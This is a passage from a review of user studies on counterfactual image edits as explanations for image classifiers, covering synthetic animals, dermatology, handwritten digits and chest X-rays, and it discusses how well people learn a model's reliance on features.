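In an easier task, workers predicted whether removing another object from the same picture would change the model's answer. They scored 67.0% after seeing two edits and 61.3% without seeing any.

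### Finding out what the model relies on

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared edited images with ordinary images sorted by the classifier's output. Any developer could use this baseline, and it is harder to beat than showing people nothing.

They generated pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also correlated with the class, while the background colour and the animals' posture did not. The classifier is an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$ and can turn the features back into the image exactly. Its score is $w \cdot z + b$, so an edit follows directly from the weights:

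$$x' = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

This is the shortest edit from the linear example in the theory section, but made in feature space instead of pixel space. The edited image comes from running the classifier backwards, so it can't reflect what a second model has learned about how the animals look.

All participants had a degree and had passed a quiz on the task. They judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw rows of edited images, and another saw a grid of 50 unedited images in five columns, ranging from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. A third group saw highlighted regions that were supposed to represent concepts inside the network. Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers.

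| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier? | Correct with edited images | Correct with sorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The difference between the averages was not significant (P = 0.441), in a comparison that Sixt and colleagues had registered in advance. The edits helped people find the colour bias, which was the harder one to see in the sorted images, but they also led some people to suspect the background. Those two differences are significant, but the tests were not planned. The concept group averaged only 32%, worse than guessing.

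The edits caused the background errors by also changing the background slightly. A separate network measured an average change of 0.045 in background colour, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour and 0.662 for leg position. Of the 21 participants who noticed the background changing, 12 concluded that it was relevant and nine thought the change was too subtle to matter.

Those 12 weren't entirely wrong, because changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's answers, not far below the 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. But block shape tends to push the score in a consistent direction, while the background pushes it either way. A single edit can't show whether the direction is consistent, so people need to see many edits to tell a bias from instability.

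In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) had two dermatologists examine edited images for five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that separate melanoma from harmless look-alikes. For each classifier they used 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, and 92 ordinary photographs. The generator, based on Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, turned each image into one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant. The dermatologists compared these two with each other instead of with the original, so a flaw that the generator adds to every image wouldn't appear as a difference. They didn't know which version the classifier called malignant or which classifier had guided the edit. At first they described the differences in their own words,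 and later they could also pick from a list built from those descriptions.

DeGrave and colleagues also changed the discriminator. The original version receives the edited image and the requested output, and compares the image with real images that got that output. If images that a classifier labels malignant often contain a ruler, this discriminator rewards adding a ruler, even if rulers don't affect the classifier's output. The new version checks only whether the edited image looks real, regardless of the requested output.

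The dermatologists most often noted darker pigmentation of the lesion, which they themselves use to look for melanoma. But hair, skin texture and the pinkness of the surrounding skin also changed. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave explains that pinkness may simply reflect the lighting or the camera's colour balance.

The researchers then checked the finding about pinkness by shifting the colours of 20,260 images by a fixed amount. Making the images pinker moved the classifier DeepDerm's output towards benign, lowering it by up to 0.17, and moved the app Scanoma's output towards malignant. Both effects match what the dermatologists had seen in the edits. This is the strongest evidence among the studies in this section that edited images taught people something true about a model, because the check didn't depend on the generator or on anyone's opinion.

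It covers only one attribute, though, because no reliable tool can add hair or a pigment pattern without changing anything else. The dermatologists also examined only pairs that had changed the classifier's answer and passed a check for visible artefacts. The researchers did not have anyone look for the same biases in sorted images, which did almost as well as edits in the study by Sixt and colleagues. The method can also miss rare features and patterns that a dermatologist has no words for.

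### Whether the smallest edit is the most useful

Researchers tend to make edits larger when they show them to people. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight on restoring the original from 100 to 3 so that the changes would be visible. Mertes and colleagues trained their generator to make the classifier certain of the new diagnosis. Like cross-entropy, their loss keeps raising the new diagnosis's probability, $p$, after the answer has flipped, with a gradient of magnitude $4p(1-p)^2$ on that diagnosis's logit. Mertes and colleagues wanted changes that a layperson couldn't miss, but warn that experts may find them exaggerated. For experts, they suggest aiming just past the boundary, at probabilities such as 0.49 and 0.51, though they have not tested this thoroughly.

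Delaney and colleagues asked people to make the edits themselves. In their main study, 42 computer science students saw 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misclassified. The students were told both the wrong label and the right one, then used a pen and an eraser to change each image to help the classifier label it correctly. Half of them were told to make the smallest possible change. Five more students did the same for 30 doodles of objects such as bicycles and pizzas. The researchers then ran four algorithms on the same images.

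On the digits, people's edits were significantly larger than those of three algorithms, including the search by Wachter and colleagues. Only REVISE, which redraws the image from a latent code, made edits of similar or greater size. Students who had to make the smallest change made smaller edits, but still larger ones than the algorithms did. When the classifier labelled a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels almost invisibly. The classifier also gave the right label a higher average probability on people's digits (0.94) than on those of the best algorithm (0.66).

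The drawing tool explains part of the difference in size, because a pen stroke on an enlarged digit can't produce the faint grey changes that an algorithm can spread over the image. The researchers also averaged everyone's edits of a digit into one image before measuring it. The averaged image can't be further from the original than the individual edits typically are, so averaging can only have made people's edits look smaller. It also removes the quirks of each drawing, which probably made the human edits look more typical of their class than they were.

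Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer edits that resemble a typical member of the new class. But the students never chose between a small edit and a large one, and they knew nothing about how the classifier worked. Their drawings show what they think a clear 5 looks like, which may differ from what the classifier relies on. The study does show that people don't naturally explain a mistake with the smallest possible change.

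None of these studies varied edit size alone and then measured what people had learned, but indirect evidence favours few, obvious changes. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, some participants missed faint changes and others read too much into them. This fits the view of Bender and colleagues that changing one feature decisively is better than minimising the total distance from the original.

### Whether realism earns trust

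A realistic edit can still lose details that matter to a doctor. If a pacemaker disappears from a chest X-ray, the edited image may seem to show a different patient. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, adapted Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration to prevent this. They kept its two reconstruction terms but measure the error between the original $x$ and the restored image $x'$ as

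$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j \frac{S_j(x) \odot \|x - x'\|_1}{\sum S_j(x)} + D_{\text{KL}}\left(O(x) \,\|\, O(x')\right)$$

where $S_j$ marks an anatomical region, such as the heart, and $O$ is the output of a network that detects objects. The first term averages the error within each region, so a small region counts as much as a large one. The second grows if the detector no longer finds an object, such as a pacemaker, where it found one before.

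The new loss only partly solved the problem. Pacemakers remained detectable in 52% of the edited images, up from 40% with a plain L1 loss, and other hardware in 63%, up from 32%. The detector is only about 80% accurate, so some devices counted as missing may still be there. As in the original method, the loss doesn't penalise changes the generator can undo, such as removing a pacemaker and putting it back.

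Twelve radiology residents then judged explanations of a classifier that detects enlarged hearts. For each of six X-rays, they first saw the classifier's decision alone and then, in random order, a heat map, a video made with an ordinary CycleGAN and a video from the new generator. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with several statements.

| Statement, in short | No explanation | Heat map | CycleGAN | New generator |
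|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the AI decided | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes relate to an enlarged heart | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like chest X-rays | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images show the same patient | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

The residents found CycleGAN's images more realistic but less informative than the new generator's. CycleGAN often kept images realistic by changing very little. In 23 of 72 responses, residents said they could see no change, and only 43% of CycleGAN's edits moved the classifier's probability by more than 0.8, compared with 91% for the new generator. The added realism didn't lead residents to find the images more informative, but this was an easy case because an image that barely changes is easy to recognize as uninformative.

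For understanding, the only significant difference was between the new generator and no explanation (p = 0.018), so the new generator did not significantly beat the heat map. The analysis treats the 72 ratings per condition as independent, although they come from 12 people, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

The paper's text reports that people chose the new generator's explanation as the most helpful in 57% of responses, but a table lists its mean as 0.24. The table is probably wrong, because a mean of 0.24 would give a test statistic of about 3.5, while 0.57 would give about 25, which is much closer to the reported 21.5.

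The residents' comments on decisions shown without an explanation are more worrying. In 23 responses, they said they understood the classifier because its answer was correct, or assumed that it compared the width of the heart with that of the chest, as they would. An edit that enlarges the heart would reinforce this assumption, even if the enlargement came mostly from the generator and the classifier relied on something else. None of these studies tested whether people would notice this mismatch. Such a test would show them equally realistic edits, only some of which represent the classifier correctly.

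Several recent medical studies test whether edited images look real to experts, rather than what people learn from them. For *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists assessed 100 mammograms from which a diffusion model had removed the lesion. The researchers suggest that some apparent flaws were already in the source images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025), experts couldn't distinguish edited colour photographs of the retina from real ones, though they did better than chance on cross-sectional scans. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026) reports that radiologists detected few AI-generated X-rays when viewing them one at a time.

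The participants in COIN's study, by contrast, could usually pick out the original when shown it beside the edit. As generators improve, people will less often see flaws that suggest an edit may be misleading. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026) describes an experiment closer to practice, in which medical students and doctors judge whether an X-ray is real and then plan the patient's treatment. The experiment tests whether the image's source affects the plan, but not whether people understand a classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) does not test whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing models, leaving that to future work.

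### Satisfaction and correct prediction

In the pneumonia study, the group with edited X-rays predicted better than the LRP and LIME groups and was also more satisfied, by 0.70 and 0.64 standard deviations respectively. Its extra confidence was justified because it came from the predictions that people got right.

Trust was a less reliable sign of how well participants could predict the classifier's answers. Mertes and colleagues found that participants shown LIME heat maps trusted the classifier about as much as those shown edited X-rays, but were much worse at predicting its answers. These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the most satisfied individuals were also the best at predicting.

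The residents in the study by Singla and colleagues rated their own understanding but never had to predict a decision, so the study can't show whether their ratings were accurate. Sixt and colleagues considered asking people whether a model was fit for use, but participants in their pilot studies approved models despite knowing the models were biased. Outside imaging, Delaney and colleagues describe a carefully controlled experiment with a simulated app that gave advice on insulin doses. People predicted the right dose advice no better with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, and they followed the app even when it was wrong.
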